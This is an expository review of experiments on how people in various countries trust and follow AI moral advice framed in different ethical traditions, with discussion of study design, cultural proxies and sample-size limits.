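# How people in different cultures respond to AI moral advice framed in different ethical traditions

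## Ethical traditions as ways of framing advice, and how responses are measured

An AI moral adviser is any AI system, chatbot or robot that tells a person what they ought to do. Philosophers discussed such machines before anyone could build them, often as a kind of "ideal observer" that would give consistent advice free of human bias and emotional ties. Systems since built along these lines include Delphi, a prototype from the Allen Institute for AI that models moral judgments, and a chatbot trained on the writings of the ethicist Peter Singer. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT also give moral advice when asked, although OpenAI did not design ChatGPT for that purpose.

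A piece of moral advice usually combines a verdict, which tells the person what to do, with a framing, which is the kind of moral reason given for it. Two advisers can agree that a man should keep a promise to his uncle, one because breaking promises is wrong and the other because the whole family will be happier if he keeps it. Moral traditions supply different kinds of reason, and these do not carry the same weight everywhere. Confucian ideas about family duty, for example, have a much longer history in East Asia than in Europe. People in different cultures may therefore respond to different framings, which would be a reason for an adviser to suit its framing to the user. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer depends heavily on how researchers set up the comparison.

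### Five traditions, one verdict

Deontological ethics holds that some acts are right or wrong in themselves, according to duties, rights and rules that bind everyone. On this view, murder is wrong even when it would have good results. Immanuel Kant is its best-known proponent.

Utilitarian ethics judges an act only by its consequences and requires the greatest total good for everyone affected. It departs from common moral intuition by permitting harm to some people when that produces more good overall (instrumental harm), and by counting strangers' interests as equal to one's own and one's family's (impartial beneficence). Myers and Everett (2025) point out in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* that philosophers who accept one of these claims tend to accept the other, but that the link is weak among ordinary people.

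Virtue ethics, which in the West goes back to Aristotle, starts from character. Someone making a decision considers what a good person would do and what sort of person the choice would make them.

Confucian role ethics places duties inside particular relationships, such as those of child and parent or student and teacher. Kim, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Robots as Moral Advisors*, accept that it can be seen as a type of virtue ethics, but note that a person could cultivate some of Aristotle's virtues in seclusion and could not be a good daughter alone. The label "role ethics" belongs to one modern reading of the Confucian texts, by philosophers including Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont.

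Religious ethics grounds duties in the will of God, a sacred text or the teaching of a religious community. Its content overlaps with that of the other traditions, since the same scripture may contain commandments, portraits of good character and duties to parents. It differs in the authority behind its advice, which may have little influence on someone outside the faith.

Suppose a student has an essay due in the morning and a friend's old essay on the same topic, and is tempted to copy it. An adviser could draw on any of the five traditions to talk her out of it:

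- Deontological: "Don't copy it. Passing off someone else's work as your own is wrong, even if nobody ever finds out."
- Utilitarian: "Don't copy it. You would learn nothing and honest students would lose out, and that outweighs one free evening."
- Virtue-based: "Don't copy it. An honest person hands in her own work, and copying would make you a cheat."
- Role-based: "Don't copy it. A good student gives her teacher honest work, and a good friend doesn't get her friend into trouble."
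- Religious: "Don't copy it. God wants you to be truthful in small things as well as great ones."

It is hard to write advice that draws on only one ethical tradition. The role-based advice above mentions trouble for a friend, a consequence that a utilitarian could also cite. Published materials have the same problem. Kim and colleagues illustrate role-based advice with an engineer who could falsify an emissions report, and their sample message warns of damage to the health of other members of the community. If people respond well to a message like that, they may be responding to the role or to the harm.

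### Separating the framing from the verdict

Much of the experimental work on moral advice grew out of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person. In the footbridge version, someone must push a man off a bridge to stop it. These cases, which psychologists call sacrificial dilemmas, suit the study of moral judgment because utilitarian and deontological ethics seem to give opposite answers. This is a drawback for studying framing, because changing the reason given for the advice also changes the verdict.

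In Myers and Everett's materials, the adviser's reasoning varied together with its verdict. The utilitarian adviser endorsed the sacrifice because it "would bring about better consequences overall", and the non-utilitarian adviser rejected it because "killing people is just wrong". A participant who trusts the first adviser less may dislike reasoning from consequences, or may just dislike advice to kill somebody. Myers and Everett adjusted for whether each participant agreed with the verdict, which helps but does not fully separate the two explanations, because a person can accept that a sacrifice is right and still be wary of anyone who recommends it, on whatever grounds. Isolating the framing would also require an adviser who recommended the sacrifice out of a duty to rescue, or one who opposed it because a society that permits such killings would be worse for everyone.

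*Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) describes two further problems with these dilemmas. Choosing the utilitarian option always means rejecting the deontological one, so the choice may reflect strong concern for outcomes or weak concern about breaking a norm. The utilitarian option also nearly always requires acting, and the deontological option doing nothing. Gawronski and Ng reverse this with a variant of the footbridge case in which a man is about to fall in front of the trolley, his body would save the five, and a bystander could grab his arm. Here the norm requires action, while inaction leads to the better total outcome. Someone who refuses to push in the first case and fails to grab in the second was avoiding action rather than following the norm. Gawronski and Ng therefore use a statistical model, based on four versions of each dilemma, to estimate sensitivity to consequences,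 sensitivity to norms and a general preference for inaction separately. Advice such as "don't push him" may likewise persuade people who simply prefer not to act.

The robot honesty studies avoid most of this by keeping the verdict the same. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, every participant who received moral advice heard that they should not cheat, and only the reason varied. It appealed to a rule, to the participant's character or to their role in a community.

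In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) varied the recommendation and the reason for it independently. They took eight everyday dilemmas, each with two options and two competing personal values, and wrote four replies to each, using each value to support each option. A parent wondering about a promotion might be told to turn it down to be present for her children, to turn it down to stay free for a bigger offer, or to accept it because the money is a way of caring for her children. The 121 participants, all in the United States or the United Kingdom, first filled in a values questionnaire. They then compared three advisers: one matched both their values and the decision those values favoured, one matched only the decision, and one matched only the values.

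When participants chose whom they would ask for advice, they picked the adviser that shared only their values 40% of the time, the full match 31% of the time, and the adviser that shared only their decision 29% of the time. Reasons seem to matter separately from decisions, but Park and colleagues inferred each participant's favoured decision from the questionnaire rather than asking for it, so the "opposing" decision may sometimes have been the one the participant wanted. The reasons also appealed to personal values such as achievement or security, not to ethical traditions. A person who likes advice that mentions family may have no view on Confucian or utilitarian ethics.

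### Trust, judgment and behaviour

Researchers measure the response to advice in several ways. One is stated trust, which is how trustworthy people say an adviser is. Myers and Everett measured it with one question on a seven-point scale. Stated trust is easy to collect and to compare between countries, but participants do not have to act on their ratings.

Judgment change is how far a person's moral judgment moves towards the advice. Some experimenters give opposite advice to different groups and compare the groups' answers afterwards. Others ask the same people about the same dilemma before and after the advice, which shows directly whose judgment changed and by how much.

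Behaviour here means what people do when they have something to lose. In the robot studies, participants roll a die in private and report the number, which determines their bonus. Researchers can't tell whether any one person lied, but if the group reports the best-paid numbers more often than chance would explain, some of its members have lied.

These measures often give different results. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, gave 1,269 people in the United States advice on the footbridge dilemma, taken from ChatGPT's answers of December 2022. They told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral advisor. Among people who followed the advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated their advisor's moral authority lower (2.79 against 3.19 on a scale from 0 to 6, when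 the advice included an argument). Yet ChatGPT's advice had a very large effect on moral judgments. With an argument, 70% approved of pushing the man when ChatGPT recommended it, and 27% when ChatGPT advised against it. Telling participants that the advice came from a moral advisor instead of ChatGPT made no statistically detectable difference to these judgments.

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) found a similar split with everyday dilemmas in Britain. Participants rated a human philosopher as more trustworthy than an AI system when both gave altruistic advice, but whether the advice was attributed to the philosopher or the AI made no detectable difference to their judgments.

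The gap has several plausible explanations. A trust rating concerns the source, but a judgment can respond to the content, so people can accept a good point from an adviser they distrust. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find dilemmas uncomfortable, use any advice as a way out, and justify it afterwards. Landes and colleagues think people defer case by case, whenever the advice seems good enough. Behaviour adds another obstacle, because people who agree that cheating is wrong still lose money by not cheating. The adviser's role also matters. In Park and colleagues' study, participants declined all the advisers 12% of the time when the task was to consult one, and 38% of the time when the adviser would act for them.

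Krügel and colleagues removed the argument from half of the advice, and that half was no less influential. Landes and colleagues likewise found that advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, although absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. If including a reason makes so little difference to people's judgments, replacing one respectable reason with another probably won't make much difference either. A framing effect may be easier to find in ratings of the adviser than in what people go on to think or do.

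### Stand-ins for culture

No experiment measures culture directly. Researchers use something easier to record, and the choice affects what they can find.

Studies most often use country as a stand-in for culture. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), for example, covers 6,896 people in 12 countries. This is reasonable, because countries have their own schools, laws and media, but it is crude. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) pooled 558 studies of cultural values and found that about 80% of the variation lay within countries. Two people from the same country can easily differ more than the averages of two countries do. Grouping countries together is even cruder. One study, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, compared India with a pool of countries from the OECD, whose mostly rich members include Norway, Mexico and Japan.

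Language is a convenient but imperfect proxy for culture in chatbot research. A user's first message shows their language, but many countries share a language and many people speak more than one. Language can also change a judgment without any change of culture. Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, found that people gave more utilitarian answers to dilemmas in a foreign language than in their own, and attributed this to a weaker emotional response. Later research suggests that the effect is small, but researchers who test bilingual people in English could still mistake it for an effect of culture.

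*Religion binds people culturally across geographic borders*, from the London School of Economics, describes an analysis of survey answers from 243,118 people in 88 countries. People who shared a world religion were culturally more alike, within and between countries, than people who did not. Christians, Jews and Buddhists differed little from non-religious people on many dimensions, while Hindus and Druze differed a lot. However, religious affiliation does not show how devout a person is or whether they would want religious advice from a machine.

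The remaining option is to score individuals, usually with the four-part scale of individualism and collectivism from Triandis and Gelfand (1998), *Converging Measurement of Horizontal and Vertical Individualism and Collectivism*. Individualists put personal goals first, and collectivists the group's. "Horizontal" means that people see one another as equals, and "vertical" that they accept or seek a hierarchy. In the version that Kim and colleagues used, participants rate 16 statements from 1 to 9, four for each combination.

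| Pattern | What matters to high scorers | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal individualism | Being distinct and self-reliant, without seeking status | "I'd rather depend on myself than others." |
| Vertical individualism | Gaining status in competition with others | "Winning is everything." |
| Horizontal collectivism | Common goals and good relations among equals | "I feel good when I cooperate with others." |
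| Vertical collectivism | Sacrifice for the group and respect for its authorities | "It is my duty to take care of my family…" |

Triandis and Gelfand found the same four clusters of answers among 326 students at a South Korean university that earlier work had found in the United States. The evidence that the scale measures these patterns accurately is weaker. When 127 students in Illinois also answered a set of everyday scenarios designed to measure the same four patterns, their scores on the two measures correlated at 0.51 for vertical individualism, 0.41 for horizontal collectivism, 0.29 for vertical collectivism and 0.11 for horizontal individualism. The two kinds of collectivism were also hard to tell apart, with a correlation of 0.50 between them on the rated statements.

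Individual scores capture the variation within countries that national averages hide. But Taras and colleagues object that values make a culture only when a group shares them, and that without a known group the researcher is probably studying personality. This objection applies to Kim and colleagues, who recruited only in the United States. Their scores compare more and less competitive Americans, and don't show whether Koreans and Americans differ in the same way.

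Whichever proxy for moral tradition a researcher uses, differences between groups may have other causes. Hagerty and Rubinov (2019), in *Global AI Ethics*, warn against treating culture as a list of fixed national traits. They retell the case of a doctor in California whose patient, a recent immigrant from Mexico, kept missing his son's clinic appointments. The doctor suspected that cultural beliefs about medicine were the reason, but the man drove a bus for low pay and could not afford the time off. Income, schooling and experience with chatbots could similarly produce differences between countries.

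### Why only a reversal favours adapting

Even a real cultural difference does not always give an adviser a reason to adapt. The example below uses invented figures. Two countries have equal numbers of users, and an adviser can frame the same verdict in terms of roles or rules.

| Share of users who accept the advice | No reversal | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Country A: role-based advice / rules | 60% / 50% | 60% / 50% |
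| Country B: role-based advice / rules | 55% / 50% | 45% / 55% |
| Average if everyone gets role-based advice | 57.5% | 52.5% |
| Average if everyone gets rules | 50% | 52.5% |
| Average if each country gets its better framing | 57.5% | 57.5% |

In the first column, role-based advice leads by ten points in country A and five points in country B. A large enough study would show that culture changes the effect of framing, but because role-based advice does better in both countries, an adviser could use it for everyone without lowering acceptance. In the second column, the better framing differs between the countries. Neither framing exceeds 52.5% when used for everyone, and adapting to the country raises acceptance by five points over either. Adaptive framing has an advantage in acceptance only when the order reverses in this way.

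How much adaptation helps depends on who the users are. If 90% of them live in country A, 58.5% accept the advice when everyone gets the role-based framing, and 59.5% accept it when every user gets the framing that suits them. Each user who gets the wrong framing is ten percentage points less likely to accept the advice, so misjudging one user in ten cancels the one-point gain. Such errors are likely because the stand-ins for culture are imprecise.

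Demonstrating a reversal also requires many participants. A researcher needs about 385 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 50% at the usual significance level. Testing two framings in two countries requires four groups, or roughly 1,500 people. With 50 people per group, chance can easily produce a false reversal or hide a real one.

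## Experiments on which moral advisers people trust

Most experiments on trust in moral advisers come from Britain and the United States. They cannot show whether responses reverse between cultures, but they can show whether people in one population react to the adviser's moral theory, its verdict, or the fact that it is a machine. Myers and Everett ran the most detailed set, four studies with 2,604 participants in the United Kingdom. They preregistered their predictions and planned analyses for all four.

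### Advice to sacrifice one person

The first study had 1,008 participants. Some read about two human experts and the others about two AI systems. Each adviser commented on a different sacrificial dilemma. In two of the four dilemmas, the victim's death is the means of saving the others: smothering a crying baby so that soldiers don't find the people hiding in a cellar, or crashing into a motorcyclist to prevent a pile-up. In the other two, the death is a foreseen side effect of redirecting poisonous gas from a hospital room with several patients into a room with one person, or of moving oxygen on a damaged submarine away from one unconscious person to a level with more people.

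Every participant saw one adviser endorse a sacrifice and another reject one. Both advisers began with "An important principle in ethics is". The utilitarian adviser's principle was to think about the greater good, which here favoured killing one person, while the non-utilitarian adviser's was that killing is wrong even if it "has good consequences in a specific case".

Before seeing the advice, participants rated their own view of each dilemma from 1 (definitely reject the sacrifice) to 7 (definitely make it). Afterwards they rated, also from 1 to 7, how trustworthy the adviser was and how willing they were to trust it on other issues. They also said how much they would blame someone who followed the advice, and whether they expected to agree with the adviser about a different moral problem.

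Participants trusted the AI advisers less than the human ones, although both gave the same advice. They were also less willing to rely on the AI advisers for other issues and blamed people more for following their advice. Even so, ratings of the AI advisers tended to be above the midpoint of the scale.

The effect of the moral theory on trust depended on the dilemma. Participants trusted the utilitarian adviser less when the death was a means and more when it was a side effect. Across all the dilemmas, the kind of advice made no significant difference. This pattern matched the participants' own opinions, as 70% favoured the sacrifice in the side-effect cases and 42% in the means cases.

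Myers and Everett therefore controlled for how far each participant agreed with the advice. Agreement strongly predicted trust, with standardised coefficients of 0.58 in the means cases and 0.48 in the side-effect cases. With agreement held constant, participants trusted the non-utilitarian adviser more in both types of case, but the coefficient was only 0.09. This coefficient is not strictly comparable with those for agreement, because agreement varies by degree while the advice was one of two kinds. Still, trust clearly depended a great deal on whether the adviser shared the participant's opinion, and a little on the adviser's moral theory.

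The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* says that people trust AI advisers less than humans "particularly when AI systems base their advice on utilitarian principles". This could be read as saying that utilitarian advice reduces trust in an AI adviser more than in a human one, which the first study does not show. The reduction in trust did not differ significantly between human and AI advisers (p = .059), and the difference was further from significance once the analysis included agreement. People trusted an AI that recommended smothering the baby less both because it was an AI and because of its advice, but they also trusted a human adviser less for giving that advice.

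Participants who agreed with a human adviser tended to expect further agreement on other problems, but those who agreed with an AI adviser were less inclined to. An AI adviser that matched its advice to each user's opinion might therefore gain less trust than the strong effect of agreement suggests.

### Advice to put strangers first

Refusing to kill is only one way of departing from utilitarianism. In their second study, with 1,030 participants, Myers and Everett kept the baby and motorcyclist dilemmas as tests of instrumental harm and added two about impartial beneficence. In one, an engineer can spend a week building houses for a charity, as she had planned, or be with her mother, who is lonely and housebound after an operation. In the other, a man can give his savings to an effective charity abroad or help to buy a guide dog for a child at his son's school. The utilitarian adviser again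 appealed to the greater good, while the non-utilitarian adviser appealed to "special duties" to people close to us.

Participants trusted the non-utilitarian adviser more in both kinds of dilemma. After the researchers controlled for agreement, participants still preferred the non-utilitarian adviser in dilemmas about instrumental harm, but not in those about impartial beneficence.

| Type of dilemma | Participants who favoured the utilitarian option | More trusted adviser | More trusted adviser, with agreement held constant |
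|---|---|---|---|
| Harm as a side effect (Study 1) | 70% | Utilitarian | Non-utilitarian, slightly |
| Harm as a means (Study 1) | 42% | Non-utilitarian | Non-utilitarian, slightly |
| Harm as a means (Study 2) | 45% | Non-utilitarian | Non-utilitarian, slightly |
| Strangers or people close by (Study 2) | 22% | Non-utilitarian | No detectable difference |

The last row is the most relevant to comparing ethical traditions, because an appeal to what a daughter owes her mother is close to role-based advice. British participants trusted the adviser who made this appeal, but apparently because they already thought that the mother should come first. The study provides no evidence that the appeal to the relationship itself increased their trust.

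For instrumental harm, the remaining penalty was larger for human advisers than for AI advisers (p = .019). Myers and Everett suggest that people penalize AI advisers less for utilitarian advice because they expect it from them. Participants were more surprised when an AI gave non-utilitarian advice than when a human did. An AI adviser could then be useful for raising options that a human would be reluctant to mention. However, the difference in penalties comes from one of several analyses and did not appear in the first study.

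### Predictability

One explanation for the distrust of utilitarians is that they are hard to predict. Someone who weighs up each case, rather than refusing ever to kill, might decide that killing you would do more good than harm. Myers and Everett tested this idea in two smaller studies by showing participants how the same adviser responded to three versions of a dilemma.

In the first of these, 189 participants read about the crying baby again. In one variant, the father used a pillow instead of his hand, a detail that should not matter. In the other, the number of people in hiding rose from five to 100. Participants most trusted an adviser who rejected the sacrifice every time, ahead of one who changed verdict when the number rose. But most participants thought the killing was wrong even to save 100 people, and no adviser was consistently utilitarian, so the study could not distinguish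 trust in consistency from trust in consistent opposition to killing.

The next study, with 377 participants, fixed both problems. In its scenario, an armed man has planted explosives in an office and will call off the explosion if James kills a colleague at random. The irrelevant change replaced James with Julie, and the relevant one raised the number of people at risk from five to about 1,000.

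| Adviser | Kill one to save five? | Same case with Julie | Kill one to save 1,000? | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always non-utilitarian | No | No | No | Highest |
| Always utilitarian | Yes | Yes | Yes | Between |
| Responds to the numbers | No | No | Yes | Between |
| Responds to the wrong detail | No | Yes | No | Lowest |

Trust in the two advisers in the middle did not differ significantly. Predictability seems to explain part of the pattern. Participants agreed about equally with the adviser who always refused and the one whose advice depended on the numbers, yet they trusted the first more. Predictability cannot explain the whole pattern, because participants trusted the adviser who always endorsed the killing less than the one who always refused, though both were equally predictable. It played a larger role in earlier work on human decision-makers. Myers and Everett cite experiments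 by Turpin and colleagues (2021) in which people no longer judged utilitarians less moral once the researchers had made the utilitarians seem more predictable. Three answers on one page are also a weak test of predictability, which people normally judge over months or years.

In the later of these two studies, participants had to pick the adviser most likely to be an AI, and 48.5% chose the one who always endorsed the killing. The most common choice for the human, at 38.2%, was the one who always refused to endorse it. The earlier study had no consistently utilitarian adviser, and participants thought the one who responded to the wrong detail was most likely to be an AI. People apparently expect an AI to be strictly utilitarian or, failing that, erratic.

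AI models may be no more willing than people to endorse sacrificing one person to save others. For *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and from two models in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, both long superseded. The models endorsed sacrifices no more often than the people did. In "personal" cases such as the footbridge, where someone harms another person directly, the newer model endorsed them less often than the people did.

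Garcia and colleagues then showed the answers to 153 other participants, who guessed whether a human or an AI had written each one and said whether they agreed with its decision and its reasoning. Participants tended to disagree with answers that used cost-benefit language, such as "lives" and "save". The researchers suggest that this language may have sounded like a machine. But answers that mention saving lives probably also recommend the sacrifice, so participants may have objected to the decision rather than the wording.

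### Perceived commitment to other people

Another explanation is that someone who refuses to harm an innocent person, whatever the benefit, seems to value people for their own sake and so looks like a safer friend or partner. *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment* supports part of this account. Its participants saw people who made deontological judgments as warm and people who made utilitarian judgments as competent. An earlier experiment by Everett and colleagues (2016), which Myers and Everett describe, found that utilitarians lost less trust if they said the decision had been very difficult, which showed that the victim mattered to them.

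The account also fits evidence that the penalty depends on the utilitarian's social role. In studies that Myers and Everett review, people thought that someone who endorsed impartial beneficence would make a worse friend but a better political leader, and an experiment in 22 countries found that people trusted such leaders more. We want favouritism from a friend but not from a leader. An AI adviser could resemble either, depending on whether users treat it as a confidant or as a public service.

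In *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma*, researchers used a trust game, in which one player hands money to another and hopes to get some back. Participants expected people who rejected sacrificing one person to save others to be more trustworthy than people who accepted it, but they were no more trustworthy in the game. People's trust in a deontological adviser may therefore be a poor guide to whether the adviser deserves it.

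It is unclear how far the account applies to machines. A chatbot has no friends to betray, and people may not look for warmth in it. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* covers an experiment in which a chatbot gave either a utilitarian or a deontological answer in different conversational styles. People did not automatically see a warmer chatbot as more capable of moral emotion. Myers and Everett did not measure perceived warmth or commitment, so their studies cannot show whether either explains the distrust of utilitarian AI. If commitment were the whole explanation, the penalty for utilitarian advice should be clearly smaller for an adviser that nobody credits with loyalty, but only one of their analyses found that.

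### Agreement with the verdict

The simplest explanation is that people trust whoever agrees with them. Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023) tested this in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, a registered report, meaning that the journal accepted the study plan before they collected the data. Their participants judged other people rather than AI advisers.

The 930 North American participants in the main analysis played nine trust games. In each game, they had 10 credits and could give any number to a partner. The researchers told them that any credits they gave would triple and that the partner would decide how many to return. In eight of the games, participants first learned how their partner had resolved a dilemma about a gas leak in a military hospital, where a ventilation system can send the gas into a room with one soldier. They also rated their trust in the partner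 from 1 to 5 and resolved the dilemma themselves.

Participants who favoured the sacrifice trusted utilitarian partners more than deontological ones by 1.22 points and gave them 2.66 more credits. Participants who rejected the sacrifice trusted deontological partners more by 0.79 points and gave them about 1.5 more credits. Most participants favoured the sacrifice, so on average people trusted utilitarian partners more, contrary to most earlier findings.

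Bostyn and colleagues also varied five features of the dilemma across 32 versions. Trust in utilitarians was slightly higher when the sacrifice saved ten people instead of three and when the gas was lethal. Whether the harm was a means or a side effect made no detectable difference once the analysis included participants' own judgments. Whether the harm came from action or inaction had an inconsistent effect, so it did not explain the main result.

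A single dilemma in which most people support the sacrifice is a narrow basis for a general claim. But the researchers had also run a pilot study with 272 people that included the footbridge case, where most people reject the sacrifice. In that case too, both utilitarians and deontologists trusted those who shared their view. Bostyn and colleagues think earlier studies suggested otherwise because they relied on dilemmas in which most people oppose the sacrifice. Some had also controlled for participants' general attitude to utilitarianism instead of their opinion on the specific dilemma.

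This contradicts Myers and Everett less than the titles suggest, since agreement was the stronger predictor of trust in their data too. Beyond the effect of agreement, Myers and Everett found a small preference for non-utilitarians, even in side-effect cases that included a very similar hospital dilemma. In the trust games, utilitarians preferred their own side more strongly than deontologists preferred theirs, so utilitarian partners would be favored overall even with equal numbers in both camps. The discrepancy could arise because the samples came from different countries, or because trusting an adviser is different from trusting someone with money. But it is hard to call distrust of utilitarian reasoning a general fact about people when the preference reverses between two such similar cases.

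These results make reversals between cultures harder to interpret. Suppose people everywhere reacted exactly as the participants of Bostyn and colleagues did. The utilitarian would lead by about 0.4 points on the five-point scale in a country where 60% favoured the sacrifice, and trail by about 0.2 in a country where 30% did. A researcher comparing the two countries would find a reversal, even though people in both simply trusted those who agreed with them.

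An adviser could exploit that kind of reversal only by changing its verdict, recommending the sacrifice in one country and opposing it in the other. That goes well beyond explaining the same advice in different terms. Asking each user for an opinion on the case would also work better than guessing it from their nationality. The result would be an adviser that repeats users' opinions back to them, which Myers and Everett warn against because much of the appeal of a moral adviser is that it might improve those opinions.

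Park and colleagues found little evidence that matching an adviser's reasons to people's values would, alone, make them more likely to choose that adviser. When two advisers both recommended the decision that a participant's values favoured, participants chose the adviser that also appealed to those values only 1.9 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval from −3.7 to 7.2), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

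Participants may have preferred the adviser who shared only their values because, as Park and colleagues suggest, people welcome an alternative when it comes in terms they accept. This preference weakened when participants chose an adviser for new tasks, such as drafting a message or acting for them, and could not see in advance what it would recommend. The adviser who matched both their values and their decisions gained 12.9 points on the one who shared only their values.

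An exploratory analysis of the same experiment found that people with stronger priorities among their values were more likely to choose no adviser. When the task was to draft a message to a friend, the group with the strongest priorities chose no adviser 41% of the time, compared with 16% for the group with the weakest. People who hold their deepest values most firmly may therefore be the least open to advice that appeals to those values.

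### Trust in the machine

The findings so far don't explain why people trust AI advisers less, a common result that *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* reports from 12 countries. But people often rate an AI's moral reasoning highly when they don't know an AI wrote it. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni and colleagues (2024) asked a representative sample of US adults to compare ten pairs of moral evaluations, each pair with one by a human and one by a language model. Participants thought humans had written them all, and they rated the model's answers as more trustworthy and more intelligent. The human answers came from undergraduates, and a reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the result to writing style.

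Two studies compared AI advice with that of a professional ethicist, which is harder to match. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, took 20 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They had GPT-4 answer the same letters, giving it one of Appiah's replies as an example so that style would matter less. In a pilot study, laypeople, business students and a panel of academics and clergy judged the replies without knowing who had written them. They rated the two sources as about equally useful, and chose the AI's reply 57% of the time when they had to pick one. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* found a similar slight advantage for a later model, GPT-4o, among Americans.

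In the main experiment, Meincke and colleagues divided 642 people into three groups:

- The first group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI 27.4% of the time.
- The second group read both replies, with labels showing the source, and chose the AI's reply as more useful 46.8% of the time.
- The third group read the same replies without labels and chose the AI's 53.7% of the time.

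The large difference between the first two groups suggests that reading good advice overcomes much of the initial resistance to AI advisers. However, part of the difference may come from the question, because the researchers departed from their registered wording and asked the first group to choose a source to consult, but the second to judge which text was more useful. The comparison between the second and third groups is cleaner because only the labels differed. Disclosing that the advice came from an AI reduced the preference for it by about seven percentage points, which is much smaller than the reluctance people express before they have read anything. Ratings of an unfamiliar "AI adviser" may therefore overstate how much people would distrust a real chatbot after a few useful answers. In longer exchanges, people may even prefer AI advice, as *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn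 conversations* (2026) found.

Garcia and colleagues found the same pattern in personal moral dilemmas. Participants agreed more with answers that an AI had written, but less with answers they believed an AI had written. Participants guessed the source themselves, so their disagreement could have influenced the guess. People who dislike an answer may conclude that an AI wrote it.

How people judge an AI also depends on its role. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, studied AI systems that uphold rules people have already set, such as checking a clothing company's suppliers for forced labour. Across five studies, consumers rated AI systems more highly than humans in this role, apparently because they suspect humans, but not machines, of ulterior motives such as money or pressure from colleagues.

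This could favour deontological advice from an AI. A chatbot that says "the rule is not to copy other people's work" is applying a settled norm, while one that weighs up lives is making a moral decision of its own. But Nyilasy and colleagues varied who upheld the rule, and did not compare different reasons for the same advice. Consumers may also prefer a machine that polices companies to one that polices consumers.

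None of these comparisons between humans and machines was designed to test ethical traditions, but the Wharton study prompted one suggestion about culture. According to Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?*, Appiah attributed the AI's success partly to its persuasiveness and partly to a "cultural average" it had found through its broad training. If he is right, its advice should do better with readers near that average than with readers whose moral outlook is poorly represented in its training data. The experiment did not compare readers from different cultures, so it did not test this.

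## Experiments comparing people in different countries

Myers and Everett tested only British participants, so people elsewhere may not share the preference for advisers who refuse to sacrifice anyone. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* extends the comparison to 12 countries and 6,896 participants. People generally trusted human advisers more than AI ones, particularly when the advice was utilitarian. Yet their own judgments moved towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological.

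As in the University of Kent's summary of the British studies, the word "particularly" does not necessarily mean that utilitarian advice reduces trust in an AI more than it reduces trust in a human. Either way, people in these countries would on average trust an AI adviser more if it gave deontological advice.

Wolff's doctoral dissertation for the University of Regensburg (2026) also found a larger shift after deontological advice, which changed choices in sacrificial dilemmas, while utilitarian advice had little effect. This difference could arise even if deontological reasons are no more persuasive. If most people favour a sacrifice to begin with, more people can change their minds after advice against it than after advice for it. On a seven-point scale, someone who answers 6 can move down by five points but up by only one.

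For an AI adviser that might adapt to its users, the differences between countries matter more than the average. Suppose people in nine countries trusted the deontological adviser more by 0.4 points, and people in three others trusted the utilitarian one more by 0.2 points. The average across the twelve countries would still favour the deontological adviser by 0.25 points. Someone who chose a single framing based on that average would give people in three countries the framing they trusted less.

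Looking at each country separately has the opposite problem, because small samples can produce reversals by chance. The study had about 575 participants per country. If half of them rated each kind of adviser, the deontological adviser truly led by 0.2 points everywhere, and ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, there would still be a roughly even chance that at least one of the 12 countries showed the opposite order. A reversal in one country should therefore be large, or recur in a new sample, before an adviser acts on it.

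### Trust in leaders during the pandemic

A larger experiment covered more countries, but its participants judged human leaders rather than AI advisers. For *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis*, Everett, Colombatto and colleagues (2021) recruited 23,929 people in 22 countries in November and December 2020. Earlier studies of trust in utilitarians had covered only a few Western countries, such as the United States, Belgium and Germany. Half of the 22 countries were Brazil, Chile, China, India, Israel, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The rest were eight European countries, the United States, Canada and Australia.

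The researchers used five dilemmas from the public debate about COVID-19 instead of trolley problems. All five applied in every country they studied. Three concerned instrumental harm and two impartial beneficence.

| Dilemma | Utilitarian leader | Non-utilitarian leader |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilators (instrumental harm) | Give young people priority | Give everyone equal access |
| Lockdown (instrumental harm) | Consider reopening schools and the economy | Stay closed |
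| Contact tracing (instrumental harm) | Make tracking devices mandatory | Keep them voluntary |
| Protective equipment (impartial beneficence) | Send it where people need it most | Keep it for the home country |
| New medicine (impartial beneficence) | Share it around the world | Treat the home country first |

For the self-report measure, 17,591 people rated how trustworthy a leader seemed and how likely they would be to trust that person's advice on other issues. For the behavioural measure, 12,638 people voted for either a utilitarian or a non-utilitarian leader. The winner would control a group's donation to UNICEF and could keep some of the money. Some people completed both measures.

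On both measures, endorsing instrumental harm reduced trust in leaders, while endorsing impartial beneficence increased it. Everett and Colombatto's study was a registered report, and they had predicted this pattern before collecting the data.

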